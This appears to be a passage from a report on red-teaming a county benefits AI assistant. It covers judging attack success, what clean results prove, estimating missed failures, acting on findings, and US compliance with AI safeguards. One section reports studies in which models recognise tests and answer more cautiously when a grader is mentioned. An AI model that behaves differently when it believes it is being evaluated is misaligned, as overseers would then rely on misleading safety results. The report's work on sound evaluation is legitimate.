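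*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. For Llama 3, one judge reported an attack success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%. The first judge rated Llama 2 as weaker and the second rated Llama 3 as weaker, while a human reviewer found little difference between them (4.2% and 5.0%). The second judge had counted many refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The first had missed a lot of fake news and fake reviews.

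All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human reviewer considered failures. Only one person labelled the failures, so the count is not definitive, but it suggests that teams could use reviewers' time efficiently by running two or three different automated judges and having people read the answers on which the judges disagree.

Wan and colleagues also found that judges confuse whether the system did what the attacker asked with whether its answer could hurt anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness. The county's written objectives help judges distinguish errors from harm. For example, if the assistant quotes last year's earnings limit but still urges a carer to apply, it has made an error, but it has not told an eligible person that they do not qualify.

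In a 2025 analysis based on a workshop with people from universities, government and companies, the Georgetown University research centre CSET suggested a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Testers attack the same system with and without its safeguards and compare the results. They can also measure how much they have to change a prompt to get past each version. This would show the county how much of the assistant's good behaviour depends on its filters.

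These objections apply to rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof". One leak that anybody can reproduce shows that the failure is possible, however many attempts it took to find.

### What no failures in 800 attempts would mean

CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, although people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. When a red team finds no weakness, how much that result rules out depends on the number of attempts.

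If a failure has probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10% and 5 attempts, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If n attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 10% failure | Chance of seeing a 1% failure | 95% upper bound after no failures |
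|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 3% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 1.5% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.37% |

If the 800 attempts in the even split were random and all of them passed, the upper bound on the overall failure rate would be about 0.4%. The bound for any one combination of harm, group and language would still be 45%, because each combination has only five attempts. If the assistant missed 45% of emergencies among disabled Somali speakers and never failed anywhere else, its average failure rate across the 160 combinations would be only 0.28%, which is below the overall bound.

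Kaur uses the same arithmetic to work out which claims a test can support. To keep the chance of missing a failure below 5%, testers need about 300 independent attempts if the failure happens once in 100 attempts, 3,000 if it happens once in 1,000, and 30,000 if it happens once in 10,000. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size are good evidence about common failures, but that no practical number of prompts is enough for very rare ones. Kaur is partly defending tests against critics who consider them nearly worthless.

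Red teaming alone cannot show that the county's assistant meets the rule on personal data. The rule allows no leaks, but even 200 random attempts would have a 37% chance of missing a leak that happens, on average, once in 200 tries. The county needs some other kind of evidence, such as proof that the assistant's database account cannot open a claimant's record unless that claimant has logged in.

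### Why red-team attempts are not a random sample

The calculations above assume that attempts are random and independent, but red-team attempts are neither. Testers choose where to look and use each answer to plan their next message. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. For a second trial, somebody else has to start from the beginning.

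Attempts that reword the same question also provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose the 800 attempts were 80 questions in ten wordings each. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 800 attempts are equivalent to about 421 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.37% to about 0.7%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a proper statistical model for the reported figure.

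A skilled team may find failures that residents would almost never encounter, so its clean result is better evidence than the formula suggests. A clean result is weaker evidence if the team looked in the wrong places. To check for this, Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a system with a known fault. The county already planted errors in the test copy to check its testers' effort, and it can use those errors for this test too.

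The county also needs to know how often the procedure reports a fault in an acceptable system. In an invented example from Kaur, a campaign reports a fault in 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then cuts the odds that the system is faulty to a ninth. If the campaign reported a fault in 85% of acceptable systems, a clean result would cut the odds only to two-thirds. A red team that can break any assistant will report high success rates that don't help the county tell a good assistant from a bad one.

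To estimate how often residents will get wrong answers, the county needs a separate random sample of real questions. It could draw 800 from past emails and telephone calls, remove the personal details, put them to the assistant and have benefits specialists mark the answers. If the assistant gets none wrong, the 0.4% bound applies to questions like those. Without such a sample, even thousands of tests with no failures cannot show how low the failure rate is in use, because the assistant may fail only on questions that residents ask and testers did not. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

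A random sample can miss failures that affect small groups, because it includes few of their questions. If disabled Vietnamese speakers send 0.5% of the questions, a sample of 800 will include about four from them. The county would need 59 questions from that group, with no failures, to get the upper bound on the group's failure rate below 5%.

### Forecasting failures before release

OpenAI has tried this kind of sampling on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would produce them, then checked the forecast against real use after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least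 half, the forecast got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour called "calculator hacking", but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues think their largest errors arose mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the real environment, including the model's tools. A county that replays old questions should therefore connect the assistant to a realistic copy of its claims system.

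Very rare failures will not appear even in a large sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small sets of test questions to predict the risk in much larger ones. They measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probability in a set grows in a regular way as the set gets larger, so they could predict how risky the worst question in a larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

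A factor of ten is a wide margin for an official who has set a limit. The method also assumes the test questions come from the same source as the real ones, and it needs either a great many repeated answers or access to the model's internal probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers another method, but evaluators must first build an unsafe version of the model. The paper also found that, in many cases, harmful answers too rare to notice in a test would still occur once enough people used the model. Vendors are much better placed than counties to use either method, so a county could ask its vendor for the forecasts and the assumptions behind them.

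### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose one team reports 40 failures and the other reports 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures, those 30 failures are 30% of a total of 100. Together the teams found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found.

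The estimate of 100 is imprecise. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives 97, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129. The estimate also depends on several assumptions, and if they fail, it can be badly wrong and still look plausible.

The teams must work independently. If both use the same published list of attacks, they will find the same failures and the estimate will be too low. With 20 shared findings instead of 12, the formula gives a total of 60 failures, and the teams have already found 50 of them.

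All failures must also be about equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the assistant has 20 obvious failures, each of which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 180 obscure ones, for which the chance is 10%. Each team would report about 36 failures, and about 18 of those would be reported by both, giving an estimated total of 72 when the true total is 200.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If the vendor repairs failures before the second team starts, that team cannot find them. If one team concentrates on Spanish and the other on Somali, they will share few findings however thorough they are. The county can also miss matches when two reports describe the same failure in different words. If it overlooked 4 of the 12 matches, its estimate would rise from 100 to 150. Someone therefore has to decide before the comparison what counts as the same finding, perhaps the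 same wrong rule and the same cause.

Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, but its use with AI is recent. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. In the main experiment, the calculated range included the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. That accuracy required a record of the system's final state as well as the activity logs. With two activity logs that had lost records in the same outage, the range included the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In simulations where the logs lost certain kinds of action more often than others, the ranges were usually wrong but barely wider than before, so the error could not be detected from the result.

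Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Hirashima that applied the method to language models' security audits of web applications. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied it to a review in which one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none. Chapman's formula then gives a total of 12, which implies that no defects remained to be found. None of these studies compared two red teams' findings on one AI system, so the county would be using a method tested elsewhere.

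The county could still use it, with a security firm as one team and a group of residents and caseworkers as the other, since these teams are less likely to share methods. Shared methods and obvious failures are probably the most common problems. Both make the estimate too low, so the county should usually treat 100 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. Even a perfect estimate would include only failures that such teams can find.

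Reports from real users can be used to estimate the chance that the next problem someone meets will be new. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) divide the number of problems that only one person has reported by the total number of reports. If residents in a pilot send 400 reports and 12 describe a problem that nobody else has mentioned, the estimated chance is about 3%. They present this figure as an upper bound, but it holds only on average. In their own simulation with 25 reports, it was below the true value almost half the time. The reports also have to come from people's ordinary encounters with the system, so red-team findings can't be used for this estimate.

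### What the exercise covered

A high success rate can coexist with poor coverage. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, measures coverage as the share of known attack techniques that worked at least once. An attacker who breaks every scenario with the same technique scores high on success and low on coverage. Running an automated attacker for longer may not improve coverage. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacks became much more successful but less varied over three training runs.

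Coverage figures can also make an exercise look more thorough than it was. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its first 500 successful attacks covered all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies. But for one of the two kinds of attack it tested, those first attacks covered just over 65 of the 108 possible combinations of category and strategy, or about 60%. Both studies count only successful attacks, which suits researchers who want a varied collection. A deployer should count attempts, because if only successes counted, a well-protected system would score close to zero however thoroughly testers had worked.

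The county could record its coverage like this:

| Dimension | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | The eight harms in the plan | Harms that nobody listed, or that no single conversation causes |
| Groups | Five groups, one at a time | People in several groups, such as a disabled pensioner who is also a carer |
| Languages | English, Spanish, Somali and Vietnamese | Other languages, and messages that mix two languages |
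| System parts | The conversation and the rules it draws on | The handover to telephone staff |
| Time | Two weeks in November, on one version | The week in April when benefit rates change, and all later versions |

Most exercises produce little evidence for the last two rows. CSET found that organisers usually test a model in isolation and at a single moment. It recommends testing whole systems and running a limited release to real users, whose behaviour can suggest new things to test. It also suggests limiting what a system may do, so that there is less to test. If the assistant passed every question about immigration status to staff, testers would only have to check that it did so.

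With a fixed budget, testing more widely means testing less deeply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, compares two ways to spend 50 hours: 50 testers each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks, or five experts each spend ten hours on one category. The wider plan represents the possible attacks better, while the deeper one produces attacks that can distinguish a strong system from a very strong one. The county's assistant is new and nobody knows its weak points, so its testing should start wide.

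Some gaps matter more than others, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes weighting them by estimating how much of a system's real work falls into situations with too few examples. In the county's severity-based split, 100 of the 160 combinations get two attempts each. If 70% of residents' questions fall into those combinations, most of the assistant's work is tested by only two attempts per combination, which the total of 800 attempts does not show.

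Lists of past incidents can expose gaps in testing that nobody at the county thought of. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) suggests matching test cases to the causes of known incidents and reporting the causes that no test covers. But public incident lists do not record how many people used each system without trouble, so they cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

### When a model recognises a test

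A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 24 of 37 openly available models did better than chance at distinguishing test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

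Researchers sent harmful requests to 35 models, varying how the requests were introduced. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, but only 13.2% when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the response. A tester who makes the test obvious may therefore get safer answers than an ordinary user would.

But compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the introduction said the situation was real. The models in this study seem to have become more cautious whenever the wording raised the stakes, not only when it suggested a test. Nayan and colleagues also found that some models which appeared to recognise tests were mostly recognising the format of standard test questions. The models were fairly small, so the effect may differ in size in the large commercial model behind a county's assistant.

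The county can remove obvious clues that a conversation is a test. Testers should write the way residents do, with spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences, and use invented claimants with ordinary names instead of "Test User 7". Replaying real conversations also helps. Williams and colleagues found that models judged replays to be tests about as often as they judged real traffic to be tests, and much less often than they did traditional tests. After launch, the county can compare the assistant's answers to real questions with its answers to similar test questions. A consistent difference would be a reason to distrust the earlier test results.

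### Harms that a short exercise cannot reach

Some harms take longer than two weeks to appear, such as staff coming to rely too much on a system. Residents may get used to asking the assistant and stop calling the charity that used to notice when they were in trouble. If the county closes a telephone line because the assistant handles most questions, people who cannot use the assistant lose their only source of help, and no transcript will include them.

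Other harms build up across a group even though a judge would find nothing to flag in any one conversation. Suppose the assistant's replies in Somali are accurate but slightly less encouraging than those in English, so that 47% of eligible Somali speakers apply for a benefit instead of 50%. Among 2,000 eligible people, 60 would miss out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the county would have to follow over 4,000 people in each group, which is more than its total number of Somali-speaking claimants. It would do better to track applications and awards by language for a year or more and compare them with figures from the years before the launch.

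Such problems can go unnoticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent. Infrastructure failures, which set off ordinary error alerts, were discovered within minutes or hours, while failures in how organisations evaluated their systems took months. The sample includes only incidents that were discovered and documented, so it may well understate the problem.

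### What a report may claim after a clean result

A clean result supports a narrow claim about what testers did and a somewhat wider one about what the random sample measured. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. The county should report both counts for every harm, along with the version tested, the test dates, the definition of failure, the judges' error rates, and whether a trial was a single message, a conversation or a whole campaign.

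If everything went well, its report could read:

Between 2 and 13 November, testers made 800 attempts to cause eight listed harms in version 3.1 of the assistant, in four languages. They found nine of the ten errors that the county had planted and no other failures. They made five attempts for each combination of harm, user group and language, too few to rule out frequent failures in any one combination. Separately, specialists checked the assistant's answers to 800 randomly chosen questions from residents and found no wrong refusals. If future questions are similar, the rate of wrong refusals is probably below 0.4%. Nobody tested the handover to telephone staff, other languages or effects that take longer than two weeks to appear.

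The county may not shorten this to "the assistant is safe", "the assistant does not discriminate" or "testing found no risk of data leaks". It also may not apply the 0.4% figure to leaks or demeaning replies, because the specialists checked only for wrong refusals. If a press release has room for only one sentence, it should be the one about the 800 attempts, including the version number.

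## Acting on the findings and signing off the assessment

A red team usually finds failures, and somebody then has to decide what each one means for the launch. Suppose a tester plays a carer who writes to version 3.1 of the county's benefits assistant in Somali, mentions a part-time job and asks about the carers' benefit. The assistant wrongly replies that nobody with paid work can claim it. The county then repeats the question in 20 new conversations in each language, and the assistant makes the same mistake in 9 of the Somali conversations and 1 of the English ones.

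### Recording and grading a finding

A usable record of a failure includes the testers' log of the conversation, the results of the repeat tries, and the names of the people who judged the answer. It also identifies the entry in the impact assessment that the failure affects, or notes that no entry covers it, and describes who could suffer and what they could lose. The official would learn almost nothing from "Incorrect eligibility advice, medium risk" alone. One named person owns the finding and must resolve it by a set date.

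The suspected cause should have its own field because it is often a guess at first. In this case, the developer finds that the assistant has been using a 2019 leaflet, which the county translated into Somali and never updated.

The county can then grade the finding on four factors.

| Factor | Least serious | Most serious | The carer finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A short delay or annoyance | Loss of income, housing, health or liberty | Months without a payment the carer needs |
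| People exposed | A few people in rare circumstances | Anyone who asks a common question | About 60 people a month |
| Reversibility | One phone call puts it right | Nobody can undo it | The county can backdate payments, but only by three months |
| Ease of repetition | An expert needs many attempts | An ordinary message causes it | An ordinary question, in 9 of 20 tries |

With 20 tries, the true failure rate for this question could plausibly be between 26% and 66%. If 60 Somali speakers ask a similar question each month, about 15 to 40 of them would get the wrong answer. This estimate is rough, and it is possible only because the tester asked what a real carer would ask.

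NIST's *Manage*, the part of its playbook on responding to AI risks, defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Some organisations might therefore score each finding from 1 to 4 on severity, reversibility, people exposed and ease, then add up the scores, but this can rank a serious finding no higher than a trivial one. If the assistant revealed the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the finding might score 4, 4, 1 and 1, a total of 10. A clumsy greeting that every resident sees would also score 10.

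A simple rule works better. Any harm that is both severe and irreversible gets the top grade, however few people it could affect and however hard it is to repeat. The other two factors help rank everything else. Under this rule, the carer finding gets the second-highest grade because the county can partly undo the harm.

A benefits specialist should grade each finding, because testers may be tempted to grade by how ingenious the attack was, and the developer has an interest in a low grade. Both should be able to add a written objection, which stays in the record.

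### Fix, restrict, review, accept or stop

NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Repairs, restrictions and human review are forms of mitigation, and a decision not to deploy avoids the risk. Transfer usually means insurance or a contract that makes the vendor pay. Transfer protects the county's budget but does nothing for a carer who never applies, so it should not count in the impact assessment as a response to a harm.

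The county removes the old leaflet, supplies a current translation and tests version 3.2. If 300 differently worded questions produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Another 20 conversations would not be enough, because the rate could still be as high as 14% even if all of them went well. The county should also check that the repair has not caused the opposite mistake, telling people who earn too much that they qualify. It should look for other outdated leaflets too, since other benefits may have the same fault.

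One option is to restrict the assistant's use so that it passes every eligibility question asked in Somali to staff. This is quick and fairly safe, but Somali speakers would wait longer than English speakers for the same advice, which is a new harm to include in the assessment. The restriction also needs its own test, because the assistant may not recognise every eligibility question.

Staff could review each refusal before the resident sees it. If the assistant tells 900 residents a month that they do not qualify, and each check takes four minutes, the work takes 60 hours a month. Checking only the refusals in Somali, perhaps 75 a month, would take five hours. The reviewers have to read Somali, know the rules and have the authority to overrule the assistant. If they catch 80% of the mistakes, about five of the 27 carers expected to get a wrong answer each month would still get one.

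Accepting a risk can be reasonable, especially if telephone staff make the same mistake more often than the system. The risk acceptance should state which risk remains, who bears it and why the benefits justify it. It should also set an expiry date, because a temporary exception can otherwise last as long as the system does.

The county should choose **not to deploy** the assistant if a top-grade finding remains open, or if the safeguards would cost more than the assistant saves. NIST treats deciding whether to proceed as part of managing risk and recommends considering alternatives that do not use AI. Stopping seems to be rare, since none of the six exercises that Feffer's team reviewed led to it.

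The official should decide in advance which responses each risk grade allows, as with the thresholds for passing a test. For example, the county could rule that nobody may accept a risk in the highest grade and that only the head of the benefits department may accept a risk in the next grade down.

### How the assessment's text changes

For the carer finding, the county corrects the leaflet and adds temporary human review. It changes the entry in its impact assessment as follows.

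| Part of the entry | Before testing | After testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Residents may receive incorrect information about benefits | The assistant may tell eligible carers with part-time jobs that they cannot claim |
| People affected | All users | Mainly carers who write in Somali, about 60 a month |
| Likelihood | Low | Version 3.1 failed in 9 of 20 conversations in Somali and 1 of 20 in English; version 3.2 did not fail in 300 in Somali |
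| Safeguards | The assistant advises residents to contact staff if unsure | The county replaced the leaflet on 20 November; staff check every refusal in Somali until 1 March |
| Remaining risk | Low | A failure rate of up to about 1% on similar questions, and an unknown rate on other benefits with old leaflets |
| Risk acceptance | The benefits director, with no end date | The benefits director, until 1 March |

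Nobody could have acted on the old entry, although it was not false. It did not name a benefit, a language or a loss, and its safeguard relied on residents to doubt an answer that sounded certain.

Other parts of the assessment change too. The costs now include five hours of checking a month, which reduces the expected saving in staff time. If the red team finds a harm that the assessment did not list, the county adds an entry and describes how it missed the harm. The county should keep the earlier version, with its date, so that readers can see what testing changed. If an exercise produced ten findings and the assessment's text did not change, the people who wrote it probably did not use the findings.

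### What to publish and what to withhold

Residents, journalists and other counties need to know which harms the testers looked for, how many problems they found in each grade, what the county did about them and which risks remain. They rarely need the exact wording of an attack that still works. The county also has to remove personal data, and it may need to delay publishing details of a flaw that other organisations have not yet fixed.

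OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which covers federal agencies' public lists of AI systems, has a sensible rule for such cases. An agency that cannot release some details of a system must leave out only those details and publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry to conceal inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. If an agency withholds a system for which it has waived safeguards, it must still count that system in its published total of waivers.

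Publishing the carer finding would be embarrassing but would not help an attacker, so the county should describe it in full. For a hidden-text attack, the county could disclose that uploaded documents could change the assistant's answers, but withhold the text that worked until a set date, such as 90 days after the repair. Someone other than the benefits director should approve anything the county withholds, because the director has the most to lose from publication.

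The vendor and other counties that use the same product need the complete record straight away. NIST likewise advises organisations to have a procedure for disclosing remaining risks to those who acquire or use their systems.

### Redress for people already harmed

If the county found the mistake before launch, no carer has lost money because of it. If the assistant has already been running for ten weeks, the county owes something to the carers it misled, and fixing version 3.2 does not help them.

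The county can start by searching the logs for refusals that mention part-time work. Suppose the search finds 63 wrong answers, 40 of them to residents who had logged in. Staff can call those 40 in Somali, explain the mistake and help them apply. The other 23 were anonymous, so the county would have to reach them through public notices, Somali radio and local charities. It should not require anyone to show a copy of the conversation, because few people save one.

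An ordinary appeal process would not help most of these carers, because a carer who believed the assistant and never applied has no decision to appeal against. The county therefore needs a rule that lets it accept late claims from people who received wrong advice, and money to pay them for the months they missed. If the law limits how far the county can backdate payments, it may need separate authority to pay compensation. These arrangements take time, so the county should make them before launch and describe them in the assessment.

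If the county deletes conversation logs after two weeks, it cannot find people it misled two months ago, but keeping the logs longer puts the privacy of everyone's questions about money and health at risk. One compromise is to keep only refusals for longer and restrict access to them more tightly.

### What US agencies did by 3 April 2026

The federal government is the largest recent test of whether organisations follow required AI safeguards. M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using that AI. Red teaming is not one of the named safeguards, but agencies' record on testing, impact assessments and independent review suggests how they might treat a requirement to red-team.

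Soon after the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had implemented every required practice and had paused or discontinued systems that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs also said it had complied, and it filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems. It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact systems and gave no information about appeals for the other two.

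NASA told reporters that its only high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels, so nobody could tell which systems the rules covered. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither responded nor posted updated inventories. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. One of the department's high-impact systems is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

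Some agencies changed the label on a system instead. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may have been correct, since Copilot is general office software and an agency could have labelled it high-impact out of caution. Other changes are harder to judge. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 systems across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. The 32 include tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not "the principal basis"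 for a decision.

Agencies have made little use of formal waivers. None reported approving one in the compliance plans they published in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. In 2026 FedScoop found that the independent review had been waived for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had labelled this tool not high-impact, so it should not have needed the waiver. An agency that wants to avoid the work has little reason to ask for a waiver, which has to be justified and made public, when relabelling a tool as not high-impact can remove all the requirements at once.

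### The 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory

OMB combined the agencies' lists into one inventory of 3,611 AI uses. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which AI Analytics built from OMB's data file, counts 445 of them as high-impact, the same total that Brookings reports. AI Analytics sorted the agencies' varied answers about safeguards into a few categories.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
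|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Only about one system in ten had a completed test on record, and about 71% had no answer. AI Analytics attributes the missing answers to "seven in ten agencies", but the table counts systems. This matters because three agencies reported most of the 445 systems. The VA reported 215, and Justice and Homeland Security together reported another 169.

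A blank field does not prove that an agency skipped the work, because OMB required these answers only for fully deployed high-impact systems. Many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. The VA, for instance, had only 90 deployed high-impact systems in April, so more than 100 of its entries could properly be blank.

Timing also explains some of the gaps. Agencies had to submit their data to OMB by 22 December 2025, more than three months before the safeguards were due. OMB told them to update their public inventories afterwards, and some did so more than once. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, and its latest file is dated 4 May. The VA's update is also hard to reconcile with the register. If the VA had finished testing all 90 of its deployed systems, its count alone would be twice the register's total for the entire government.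 Either the register leaves out the VA's April answers or many of those answers describe unfinished work.

These explanations do not fully account for the gaps. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact systems, where the answers were compulsory, and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. Its report appeared less than two weeks after the deadline, so it may have missed late updates. Still, the figures suggest that by spring 2026 the public could not confirm that agencies had completed the required steps for most high-impact systems in use.

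### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has had a narrower requirement for longer. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for differences in results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

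The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not set a minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

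The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The answer depends largely on how much weight its staff give the tool's output, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties. An employer with no posted audit may have no tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

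The audits that employers posted were mostly favorable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market fall below that level, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* offers a plausible reason for not posting. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

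Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Some employers or auditors had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Many applicants' sex or race was also missing from the data. When the researchers considered how these applicants might have fared, they found that the tools' ratios could often have fallen below 0.8 even where the published ratios did not.

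The state comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

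The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department's review could not have found an employer that had posted nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, but declined to set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

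WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff. This may eventually help with hiring audits, but even with more inspectors, employers can still decide privately that the law does not apply to them.

### What makes evasion easy and what makes it visible

The federal policy and the New York law share a weakness. Both depend on how heavily people rely on a system's output, and the organisation that uses the system judges that itself. An official can say that a caseworker makes the final decision, and an outsider will struggle to prove that the caseworker approves nearly everything the system recommends.

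A federal agency usually leaves a record when it decides that a system is low-risk, while an employer in New York does not have to tell anyone that it has decided its tool is exempt. The agency's inventory includes systems it considers low-risk, so Brookings and FedScoop could find the ones whose labels had changed. AI Analytics counted 110 systems that OMB's categories presume to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Anyone can ask an agency to justify one of those decisions.

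Fixed questions also help, because readers of a public table will notice a blank beside "independent review." The blank may have an innocent explanation, so the form should require one of four answers: done, not done, not yet due, or not applicable with a reason. Self-reporting alone is still weak. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI used by New York City agencies. Risk assessments were partly voluntary, and the city had no complete inventory.

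Complaints are a poor way to enforce such rules, because job applicants and benefit claimants rarely know that a system was used to assess them. An enforcer should instead check a random sample of organisations, including some that claim an exemption, and repeat part of their work. The comptroller's second review of the 32 companies shows how much a superficial check can miss.

A rule that requires red teaming should not penalise organisations more for publishing findings than for concealing them. If a published finding can cost more in court than the fine for publishing nothing, some lawyers will advise publishing nothing and paying the fine. The fine for concealment should therefore be larger than the likely cost of disclosure. Colorado's 2024 act tried another approach, a legal defence for organisations that find and cure a violation. Such a defence should not cancel the rights of people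 who have already been harmed.

### A checklist for outsiders

A journalist, residents' group or auditor can learn a lot by asking for one serious finding and tracing it from the original conversation to the signed decision. The questions below cover what this leaves out.

1. Which version did the testers attack, on what dates, and is it the version now in use?
2. Which harms in the impact assessment did they test, and which did they leave out?
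3. Who chose and paid the testers, and who could stop them from publishing?
4. Does the report give the number of attempts as well as the number of failures?
5. Does every serious finding have an owner, a decision and, if someone fixed it, the results of a retest?
6. What changed in the assessment between the versions before and after the exercise?
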